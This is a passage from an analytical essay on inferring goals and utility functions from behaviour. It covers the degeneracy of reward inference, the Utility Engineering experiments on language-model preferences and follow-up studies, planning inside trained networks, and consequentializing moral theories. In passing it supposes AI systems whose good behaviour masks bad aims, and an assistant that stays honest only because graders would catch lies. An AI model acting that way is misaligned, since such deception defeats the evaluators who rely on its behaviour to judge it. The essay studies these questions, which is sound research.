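Together, these mean that no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than a degenerate one. The fourth row is Shah's trivial utility function again, which can be long, but only when every other explanation of the same policy is long too.

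This is consistent with the AlphaGo example, where the goal gave a much shorter description than the network's numbers. If "plan to win at Go" is the shortest program for those moves, a degenerate pair can use it too, by putting the whole program, including the aim of winning, into the planner and attributing no values to the system. The total length is nearly the same, so we can't use length to decide where the goal ends and the planning begins.

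Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't even tell us whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description gets only slightly longer. A mouse that wants cheese and is good at finding it acts exactly like one that hates cheese and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann are interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. If such a system mistook the first mouse for the second, it would try to help by keeping the cheese away.

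They also argue that the explanation we would accept for a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones. It has to include details of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes, which people often disagree about. This part is a conjecture, but the problem with signs doesn't depend on it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because the mouse that values nothing can run its policy directly.

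Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't get these from behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people are rational apart from random slips would often be enough to pick out a reward, but that assumption is too strong because it ignores people's biases. Broome needed a similar norm to decide which differences between evenings at home could matter to Maurice.

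One possible assumption concerns the agent's internal workings. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She might want his money and be judging his hand from the cards on the table. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her choice is the same either way. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might see which estimate she used, but we would have to assume that a part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

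### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that all judgements about agency depend on choices like these. They define a system as having agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition, and they call these choices together a *reference frame*. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless we adopt a principle that excludes such goals.

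The choice of boundary can matter a lot. The twitching robot scores 0 for goal-directedness if its random number generator is outside the boundary, but gets the maximum unrestricted score if the generator and its starting value are inside.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof remains to be done. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as one possibility. They also call the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong. An engineer has a good reason to prefer one frame over another if only that frame lets her predict what the robot will do when she forces its first turn.

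Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, so searching and wandering look the same and every policy scores 0. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case, which makes all mice equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a goal, and it seems right that a mouse's behavior provides no such evidence when there is no cheese to find.

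Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would make the same moves in the corridor in each case. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves a theorem that makes the problem worse. If the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where it ends up, the mouse scores at least as high for reaching that place as for eating. We could swap the cheese for bread or feed the mouse beforehand, but each test separates only some of the possible goals. The three descriptions of the mouse's goal divide up outcomes differently, as do the descriptions of Maurice's evenings at home.

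Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard models describe a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculating that move quickly becomes impractical.

They are equally doubtful about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a weak test, because a network's weights determine everything it does, so the failure may only show that these classifiers were inadequate.

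A mouse can also fail because it lacks ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do in controlled tests, then asks how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. For the mouse that always goes left, we would first test whether it can smell cheese on the right. This could show whether the mouse can't smell the cheese or isn't interested in it, but only if we assume it was trying during that first test, which is another normative assumption.

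*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the general worry that attributing a goal is just interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because anyone who calculates a score has to specify the objectives it is relative to. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They allow that these measures may be useful, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings, but they reject the idea that a score reveals an underlying property of the system.

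The choice of situations may matter more in practice than this disagreement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems become more capable, because a system with bad aims may behave well when doing so serves those aims. Two aims that call for the same behaviour in every situation a developer tests will predict that behaviour equally well, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

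### Rankings as long as the verdicts

We can divide a moral theory's verdicts the way Armstrong and Mindermann divide a policy. A ranking of outcomes replaces the reward function, and a rule that turns the ranking into verdicts replaces the planner. For consequentialists, that rule is to choose the best. The Footian Procedure, which ranks the outcomes of permissible acts highest, corresponds to the reward for matching a policy. A list of duties with no ranking corresponds to the mouse that values nothing. We could also reverse the ranking and get the same verdicts by telling people to choose the worst.

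If someone's verdicts follow no pattern, the shortest way to state them is to list them, and a ranking that reproduces them has to be about as long as the list. Such a ranking fails in much the same way as the twitching robot's utility function, because it gives no guidance about cases that aren't on the list.

But a ranking can be short and still be trivial. The satisficing theory that Brown's rankings couldn't represent takes one line to state. If rankings may depend on the menu, we can represent it by assigning 1 to outcomes that are good enough and 0 to the rest. This adds one line and covers new menus, but we still derived the ranking from the theory's verdicts. Likewise, a reward for matching a policy is short whenever the policy is.

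Requiring a short ranking therefore excludes long lists but doesn't settle whether a theory is really about outcomes. Ana's ban on lying can be stated briefly either as a pair of rules or as a ranking of outcomes, first by her present lies and then by welfare. Comparing the lengths of these descriptions won't show whether lying is wrong because it makes outcomes worse, or makes outcomes worse because it is wrong. Unlike the mouse, Ana can tell us which she believes and why.

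## Language models' choices fitted with a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. For each of the larger models, a single utility function predicted most of the answers. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems and are acquiring goals of their own. The fit is a real finding, because the models could easily have given answers that no utility function over those outcomes would fit, but the conclusion about goals needs more evidence.

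### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models using a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

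The list contains 124,750 pairs, which is a lot of questions, so they fitted each utility function to 8,965 of them. A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so they used a *random utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the variation follows a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

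P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z.

Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root in the formula is 1. If a model chooses a kayak over a pet parrot 84% of the time, the kayak's average utility must be 1 higher than the parrot's. If it also chooses $500,000 over the kayak 84% of the time, the money's average utility must be 1 higher than the kayak's, and so 2 higher than the parrot's. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the money over the parrot about 98% of the time. We can make this prediction before asking the model to choose between the two, and it will be wrong if the model usually chooses the parrot.

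Mazeika and colleagues tested predictions like this on *held-out choices*, answers they hadn't used to fit the function. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the function correctly predicted the more frequent answer 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy was generally higher for models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.76).

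They also looked for circular choices like Maurice's. These were rarer in larger models, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes.

### Why the fit isn't automatic

Three outcomes form three pairs. If a model always prefers one outcome in each pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them are transitive, one for each way of ordering three outcomes, and the other two are cycles. In general, n outcomes allow 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns, of which n! are transitive.

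| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share that is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With 500 outcomes, the chance that a random pattern of choices is transitive is one in a number with more than 36,000 digits. Real models make some circular choices, so they fail this strict test, but they come much closer to passing than random choices would.

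Giving the same answer every time isn't enough for choices to fit a ranking of outcomes well. A machine could toss a coin for each pair of outcomes and stick to the result forever. On average, a quarter of its triples would be circles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Like the twitching robot with a fixed policy, the machine maximizes some utility function on histories. But a ranking of the 500 outcomes fitted to some of its choices would predict the rest no better than guessing, because the tosses are independent.

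The test is informative only because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and counted a kayak as the same outcome whatever the alternative was. If they had counted it as a different outcome for each alternative, as we could with Maurice's evenings at home, no set of answers could have formed a cycle. They also couldn't have predicted any held-out choice, since both outcomes in a new pair would have been new. Held-out choices are therefore a good way to detect a trivial representation. Anyone can write a function that fits the choices already seen, but it will predict others only if they follow the same pattern.

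### Lotteries

Transitive choices reveal the order in which a model ranks outcomes but little about how strongly it prefers one to another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0 for $100 and −1 for nothing, so the lottery's expected utility is −0.5. If the utility fitted to a model's choices about the lottery were −0.9 instead, the model would still rank all three options consistently, but it wouldn't be maximizing expected utility.

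The average difference between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (the correlation was −0.87). The trend was similar when the lotteries left out the probabilities and described an uncertain event, such as an election, so that the model had to judge the chances itself.

Maximizing expected utility is a harder test than avoiding cyclic preferences. In the random utility model, the difference in utility between two outcomes depends on how reliably a language model chooses one over the other. The method does not force those differences to agree with the language model's choices between lotteries. But the result is only a trend towards expected utility, which a language model can approach without reaching.

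### Whose ranking is it?

A very simple program could pass most of these tests. If it always chose the description that came first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle, and we could predict its held-out choices perfectly. But we wouldn't conclude that it wanted the outcomes it chose.

Language models do something more complicated, but their rankings may still not reflect the models' own aims. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues had a model play various politicians, with prompts that began, for example, "You are Joe Biden". The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The utilities for Trump describe how the model expects Trump to answer. When the prompt doesn't assign a role, the utilities may similarly describe how the model expects a helpful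 assistant to answer.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of three of the models. For the largest, a simple formula applied to this activity predicted the model's choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the model represents something close to the ranking, but it doesn't show that the model uses the ranking to pursue anything. As Shah pointed out, a machine could contain an accurate model of the world and never use it to choose what to do.

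Some of the most widely repeated results need care for a different reason. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. Saving ten times as many Americans makes up the difference, since 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46. But if the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0.46 means only that the model picks the Japanese option 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. A mild preference can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate. (These numbers are illustrative.)

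The question is also ambiguous, because it asks which of two observations about the world the model would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option die. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers depend on what it already assumes. If it assumes that doctors have already cured cancer, for example, it may assign little utility to the news that they have. A model might therefore favour one rescue partly because that news is more surprising given its assumptions.

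### Rewording and reordering

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on how they asked the question. They translated it into other languages, added typos, changed the wording and the labels, and placed it after long passages of code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values were much less stable. Reversing the order of the answer options or changing the response format often shifted the results a lot. The same happened when models compared cover letters.

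The difference may come partly from averaging. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers from both orders of the options before fitting a utility function, which removes the simplest order effects. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, it chose the same option in either order. The researchers interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they show in support that averaging over both orders improves predictions of held-out choices.

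That explanation seems reasonable, but it limits what the function predicts. A user normally asks a question once, in one order. If she puts the car first, GPT-4o will recommend the car, although its fitted utilities for the two options are about equal.

Some inconsistency may also come from switching between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model's repeated choices combine several orderings. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

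- kayak, parrot, horse
- parrot, horse, kayak
- horse, kayak, parrot

Each answer follows a consistent ranking. But overall, the model chooses the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the horse, and the horse over the kayak, each two times out of three. No single set of average utilities can reproduce these choices, however much random variation we allow around the averages.

### From answers to actions

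Because held-out pairs come from the same questionnaire as the pairs used for fitting, a utility function can predict them very well and still fail to predict what a model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the ranking isn't tied to the "A" or "B" format, though the test still measured only stated choices.

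Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five models from two companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair drawn from 72 entities, and then, in separate conversations, asked for advice about donations. The models' preference rankings closely matched their recommendation rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000, the models tended to suggest giving more to the entities they preferred. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

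The preferences were much worse at predicting how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks with several steps, the researchers found no effect.

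Zhou and Ackerman (2026) focused on this question in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted rankings for seven models in four areas: countries, religions, animal species and political policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so Mazeika and colleagues' basic result also holds in newer models. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

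In the main comparison, the two prompts differed only in whether the promised outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promises. The researchers also tried three other changes to check that the models could write better or worse when the prompt called for it.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won, leaving out ties |
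|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from 50% (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The appeal to effort rules out the explanation that the entries were already as good as the models could make them.

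*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, explains that effort matters because people show that they value one thing more than another by working harder for it, while answering "A" takes no more work than answering "B". This is a good reason to look beyond paired choices, but effort isn't the only way a preference can guide behaviour. A good doctor may like one patient more than another and treat both equally well. Similarly, developers train models to do good work whoever benefits. The experiment shows that these preferences don't act as incentives for better writing, but the donation advice suggests that they sometimes affect behaviour in other ways.

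Models may also have preferences about their own work. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to perform whichever task they chose. They picked the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. Because the choice determined what the model did next, it is better evidence of a preference than an answer to a hypothetical question. But a model that avoids tedious work may have no preference about which countries' patients survive, so we can't use one kind of preference as evidence for the other.

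*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers to questions designed to measure their preferences with their choices in strategic games. In their answers, the models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. Their choices in the games implied less concern for the partner and for the environment. A utility function fitted to the answers therefore misrepresented the preferences implied by the games, although different preferences can favour the same move.

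The models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind the strongest models of October 2026. Zhou and Ackerman used models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but left out the most advanced ones because of the cost. Slama and colleagues call their five models frontier models but don't name them. Stronger models might connect their stated preferences to their actions more closely, so an effect on effort may yet be found in them.

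### Holding out a moral theory's verdicts

We can test a moral ranking of outcomes in the same way, by fitting it to some of a theory's verdicts and checking whether it predicts the others. For satisficing utilitarianism, a ranking fitted to the verdicts on one of Brown's two menus wrongly predicts the verdicts on the other. A ranking that varies with the menu can fit both, but then we can't use the verdicts on one menu to predict those on the other. A ranking that predicted verdicts it wasn't fitted to would be informative, even if the theory's defenders denied that acts are right because of their outcomes.

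## Same behaviour from a table and a planner, same verdicts from two moral theories

Two systems can pass the same tests by different methods. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to the storeroom of a four-room building. The lobby has doors to the kitchen and the office, and each of those rooms has a door to the storeroom. The robot's sensors detect which doors are open.

One program for this robot is a table with four entries. It sends the robot from the lobby to the kitchen, sends it from the kitchen or the office to the storeroom, and keeps it in the storeroom once it is there. Another program contains a map and a target, the storeroom. It searches for the shortest open route and chooses the one through the kitchen if two are equally short. Until builders wall up a door, the two programs make the same move from every room.

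| Door walled up | Where the programs differ | Table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to kitchen | lobby | drives at the wall | goes through the office |
| Kitchen to storeroom | lobby and kitchen | gets stuck in the kitchen | goes through the office |
| Lobby to office | nowhere | – | – |
| Office to storeroom | office | drives at the wall | goes back through the lobby and kitchen |

Including the original building, there are five layouts with four rooms each, and the programs agree in 16 of the 20 cases. An engineer who tested only the third change would find no difference between them.

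She could repair the table by adding an entry for every room and every pattern of open and closed doors. With four rooms and 16 patterns for the four doors, she needs 64 entries. If she copies the planner's move into each one, the two programs are extensionally equivalent, and no change to the doors will make them behave differently. This becomes impractical for larger buildings. A table for 20 rooms and 40 doors would need about 22 trillion entries, while the planner would need only a larger map.

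### Two views of the full table

The four-entry table isn't directed at the storeroom on any reasonable view, since it doesn't adjust when a door closes. The 64-entry table is harder to classify. On a *behavioural* view, it is as goal-directed as the planner, because it reaches the storeroom in the same circumstances. On a *mechanistic* view, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents a result and uses that representation to choose actions. The planner meets this condition, but the table doesn't, because it contains only moves.

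The behavioural view is right that if the robot knocks somebody over on its way to the storeroom, it makes no difference to that person whether the robot planned the route or looked it up.

But nobody can test a complicated system in every situation. Suppose the engineer has seen the robot only in the original building and doesn't know which program it runs. Its behaviour so far fits the planner and the four-entry table equally well. If she reads the code, she can predict what it will do when the kitchen door closes. So even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to learn how the robot works.

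With the 64-entry table, reading the code no longer helps her predict moves, but it still helps her predict the effects of changing it. If she replaces "storeroom" with "office" in the planner, the robot goes to the office from everywhere. In the table, she would have to change many separate entries. A defender of the behavioural view could count the response to editing as more behaviour, but a policy covers only what a system does after each history, not what it would do with different code. This difference matters to developers because they edit and retrain their systems all the time.

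### Plans inside trained networks

The developer of a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers until the network performs well, and then has to investigate whether it works like a table or a planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed it to search for solutions. They trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's internal activity, where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. By altering that activity to represent a different route, they could steer the network along it.

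Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often represented a possible last word for the second line before starting that line. When the researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit" in one couplet, it ended the line with "habit" instead.

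The interventions are the most important part of both studies. If changing the plan in a network changes its behaviour, that is good evidence that the network uses the plan, whereas just reading the plan from the network doesn't show this.

Neither result shows that a network has a lasting aim. A system could plan its rhymes and have no preference about anything after the poem ends. A network might also plan in familiar situations and use something closer to a table elsewhere, so finding a plan in one task doesn't show how the network will behave in another.

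### Ana and her consequentialist double

Two moral theories can also agree about every case but give different reasons. Suppose Ana rejects all lying on the Kantian ground that a lie treats the listener as a mere means. Carla ranks outcomes first by whether she is lying now, and then by welfare. Both refuse to lie to the soldiers, and they agree in every other case. But Ana thinks the lie would be wrong because it disrespects the soldiers, while Carla thinks it would be wrong because a world in which she lies now is worse relative to her.

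Dreier thinks Ana and Carla disagree only in notation. He compares them to two people who both think equality helps to make an act right. One adds that equality makes the outcome good, and the other, following the philosopher John Rawls, refuses to say so. Dreier doubts that they really disagree. Developing an idea of Foot's, he suspects that our only notion of a good outcome is that of an outcome worth choosing. If so, when Carla calls the honest outcome better, she adds nothing to Ana's view that she should be honest. Brown's definition of consequentialism also doesn't depend on how a theory explains its verdicts.

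Portmore replies that a moral theory is supposed to specify what makes acts right, so two theories can give the same verdicts and still be different theories. Dietrich and List compare this disagreement to one about scientific theories that predict the same observations. Some philosophers think it matters little which of these theories we choose, which resembles Dreier's position. Others think at most one can be true, which resembles Portmore's.

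An explanation can also help people reach verdicts they don't yet have. Suppose Ana wonders whether she may bluff at poker by saying that she has a good hand. She can ask whether this disrespects players who have all agreed to be deceived, and might decide that it doesn't. Carla can't get the same answer from her ranking until somebody has decided whether a bluff counts as a lie. If she settles this by asking Ana, she is copying Ana's verdict, much as the engineer copies the planner's moves into the table.

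Carla could also adopt Ana's reason. Portmore's *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* proposes a theory called "Kantsequentialism". On this theory, an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and outcomes in which the agent treats people as mere means rank lower because people are owed respect. Respect ultimately explains why honesty is right, as it does for Ana, but here it does so by affecting how outcomes rank. Portmore classifies theories by the feature that makes an act right, rather than by the fact that ultimately explains its rightness.

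One commenter on his post agreed that this theory is consequentialist but said that it only mimics deontology. For W. D. Ross, the commenter noted, the reason to keep a promise is that you made it, not that keeping it would have a good outcome. The commenter seems right about what remains in dispute. Carla and Ana can both start from respect and arrive at honesty, but still disagree about whether the ranking plays any part in getting from one to the other.

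### Why rewrite Ana's theory at all?

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder finds three separate arguments for turning a theory like Ana's into one like Carla's.

Portmore's *intuitive argument* is that Carla can keep Ana's verdicts and also accept the attractive idea that it's always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Schroeder replies that Ana might lose something she finds equally attractive if she adopted Carla's theory. For example, Frances Kamm bases constraints on people's *inviolability*, their status as beings whom others may not violate. Violating a person doesn't change whether she has this status, so a ranking that counts violations doesn't capture the status's value. Carla also has to believe that her lie today is enormously worse, relative to her, than the same lie told by Ben or by herself tomorrow. Ana can reasonably decide that she would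 lose more than she gained by switching.

Dreier's more ambitious *assimilation argument* holds that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, so Ana is already a consequentialist. Schroeder replies with a theory that Nozick described, which tells people to maximize the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human for others' benefit. Happiness comes in amounts that we can trade off, while the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden, so someone who holds this theory has a good reason to call only happiness "goodness". Ana's theory has the same structure, with welfare in place of happiness. She can say that goodness is only one of the things that make an act worth choosing.

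These two arguments are incompatible. If "the best outcome" just means the outcome most worth choosing, the attractive idea is true by definition and gives no reason to prefer Carla's theory. And if Ana and Carla hold the same theory, Carla's can't be more attractive than Ana's.

The *pragmatic argument* is that a ranking is a useful tool, whatever makes acts right. It is compatible with the other two arguments, but it doesn't imply that Ana is mistaken. Schroeder thinks its defenders haven't shown that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. His example is health economists' use of disability-adjusted life years to measure the burden of disease. In 1996 Christopher Murray discussed evidence that people care how health is distributed, but left this concern out of the calculations because the evidence was conflicting. A ranking could include distribution, but adding up the totals is simpler,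 so that became the default.

A single ranking can also hide differences between wrong acts. Schroeder mentions a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say this is wrong but has better results than the permissible alternatives. In a consequentialized ranking, the vaccination might come just below the least good permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. Carla can partly avoid this problem by recording lies and welfare separately. She can then look up how much good a forbidden lie would have done, which she couldn't work out from its place in the final ranking.

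Schroeder concludes that none of the arguments threatens a *committed* opponent of consequentialism. But someone who hasn't yet chosen between Ana's theory and Carla's might find the intuitive argument quite persuasive.

### The same words, true or false

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that the intuitive argument undermines itself, and that the idea behind it is attractive only if acting is just a way of producing outcomes. Suppose a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The belief would have good results but would still be unjustified, because beliefs are supposed to respond to facts. If some acts are also responses, such as keeping a promise because you made it, then a promise can be a reason not to bring about the best outcome.

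Consequentializers usually count the act itself as bad. Muñoz argues that this requires a difference between acts that isn't a difference in their results. He imagines a villain who can make people vanish by thought alone. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, so he does. In another, all six will vanish unless he intervenes. He can save either the five or the one, and he saves the five. The later results are the same, but he kills someone only in the first case.

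Ana's ban is a less fanciful example. She is hiding refugees and tells the soldiers, "I haven't seen them today." This is misleading but true if she last saw the refugees yesterday, and a lie if she saw them at breakfast. Her words and aim are the same in both cases, and the soldiers leave either way. Her ban forbids only the lie, so its verdict depends on something that happened before she spoke.

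Carla could answer that one outcome contains a lie and the other doesn't. Muñoz responds to this kind of answer by arguing that the acts must already differ before we can say they produce different outcomes. Carla therefore has to admit that something besides what she brings about can matter morally, so she can no longer dismiss Ana's reasons as the wrong kind.

This seems right about where the difference comes from, but Muñoz's claim about what makes consequentialism attractive is less secure. Someone with no view about what actions are might be drawn to consequentialism because she can't see how it could be right to prefer a worse world to a better one. Dreier can also accept Muñoz's whole argument, since assimilation doesn't depend on consequentialism being attractive.

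### A gangster pays for his coffee

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that a full Kantian theory and its supposed counterpart give the same verdicts. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A virtuous customer pays too, and both have good reasons to, but only the virtuous customer acts on those reasons.

Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly. The gangster does the sort of thing a just person would do, but to act justly he would also have to know what he was doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and settled character. Kant similarly distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. On Hurley's reading, a shopkeeper who does what duty requires, but not out of respect for the moral law, fails to act as duty requires, and this is a verdict on his act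 as well as his character.

If Carla's ranking leaves out motives, she can't reproduce that verdict. She could match it by ranking honesty from respect above honesty from self-interest. But Hurley argues that her theory would then merely reproduce the Kantian one and no longer be a substantive form of consequentialism.

The first part of this argument depends on how we read Kant. Hurley acknowledges that the philosopher Mark Timmons has argued against making duty depend on motives in this way. Many people would also say that the shopkeeper did the right thing for a bad reason, and that only the reason deserves criticism. On that view, Carla can match all the verdicts on acts and leave another theory to assess character.

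An outcome can include motives without any technical obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the agent's motive among the things a broad outcome can contain. The difficulty is in saying what Carla should do once motives are included.

In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley distinguishes looking for good reasons to act from looking for the reasons it would be best to have. If Carla is honest because the highest-ranked outcome contains honesty out of respect, her reason is the ranking. To bring about that outcome, she would have to get herself to be honest out of respect, which was Ana's reason from the start.

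If Hurley is right, a Kantian can't fully judge an act without knowing how the agent came to do it. Two people who behave alike in every situation could then deserve different verdicts, much as the planner and the full table differ on the mechanistic view.

### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List offer a way to record these differences. They represent a theory by its *reasons structure*, which specifies the properties that matter in each context and how sets of those properties weigh against each other. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, and read ⊵ as "weighs at least as much as". Then

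x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y.

Suppose either Ana or Ben is choosing between two options. In one, Ana lies and welfare is 10. In the other, Ben lies and welfare is 5. Any set of properties without a lie outweighs any set with one, and otherwise more welfare outweighs less.

| Who chooses | Option | What matters on Ana's theory | What matters on Carla's theory | Verdict |
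|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana lies | the chooser lies, welfare 10 | Ana lies, welfare 10 | wrong |
| Ana | Ben lies | welfare 5 | welfare 5 | right |
| Ben | Ana lies | welfare 10 | welfare 10 | right |
| Ben | Ben lies | the chooser lies, welfare 5 | Ben lies, welfare 5 | wrong |

The two theories have the same verdicts but different structures. In Ana's theory, the same properties matter whoever is choosing, but one of them, "the chooser lies", depends on who that is. In Carla's theory, whether an option has the property "Ana lies" doesn't depend on who is choosing, but the property matters only when Ana is choosing. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the options themselves matter, so Carla's theory qualifies and Ana's doesn't.

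Every theory like Carla's has a counterpart like Ana's, with a single list for everyone, but the reverse translation isn't always possible. Satisficing utilitarianism needs only one property, "welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative", but whether an option has it depends on the other options.

The scheme can also explain verdicts that seem circular. Suppose we should save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment rather than cure one young person of a terminal illness, and save billions from a very slight impairment rather than save the 10,000. Suppose also that we should cure the young person rather than save the billions. Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if it imposes a far greater loss on someone than any loss it prevents. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when curing the young person is possible. The weighing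 of properties is then not circular, and it explains why we should cure the young person rather than help the billions.

As with outcomes, the freedom to choose properties can make the scheme trivial. If "being this option in this context" counts as a property, a reasons structure can fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List therefore require us to decide, at least provisionally, which properties are admissible before asking whether a theory fits. They also doubt that artificial properties should count, and that objection could apply to Carla's list, which needs a separate property for each person.

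### Finding an AI system's reasons

An engineer could try to find a reasons structure for an AI system by listing properties in advance, varying them one at a time, and checking whether the weights she infers predict new choices. Suppose an assistant never lies in testing. The property that matters might be that a statement is false or, if graders caught every lie, that a grader would mark it down.

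Schwarz raises this problem with an example in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. You choose coffee over peppermint tea because you like the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts your choice just as well. He objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes one property the relevant one rather than another.

We could serve the tea in red cups, and the engineer could offer the assistant a lie that graders would reward. If it lies, she can reject the hypothesis that only falsehood matters. If it stays honest, she can reject the one about graders, but the assistant might still be responding to another property that goes together with falsehood. She could also look inside the assistant for a representation of whether a statement is false, alter it, and see whether the assistant's choices change, as the Sokoban researchers did with the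 network's route. She would still need evidence that the representation tracks falsehood and not something that usually accompanies it.

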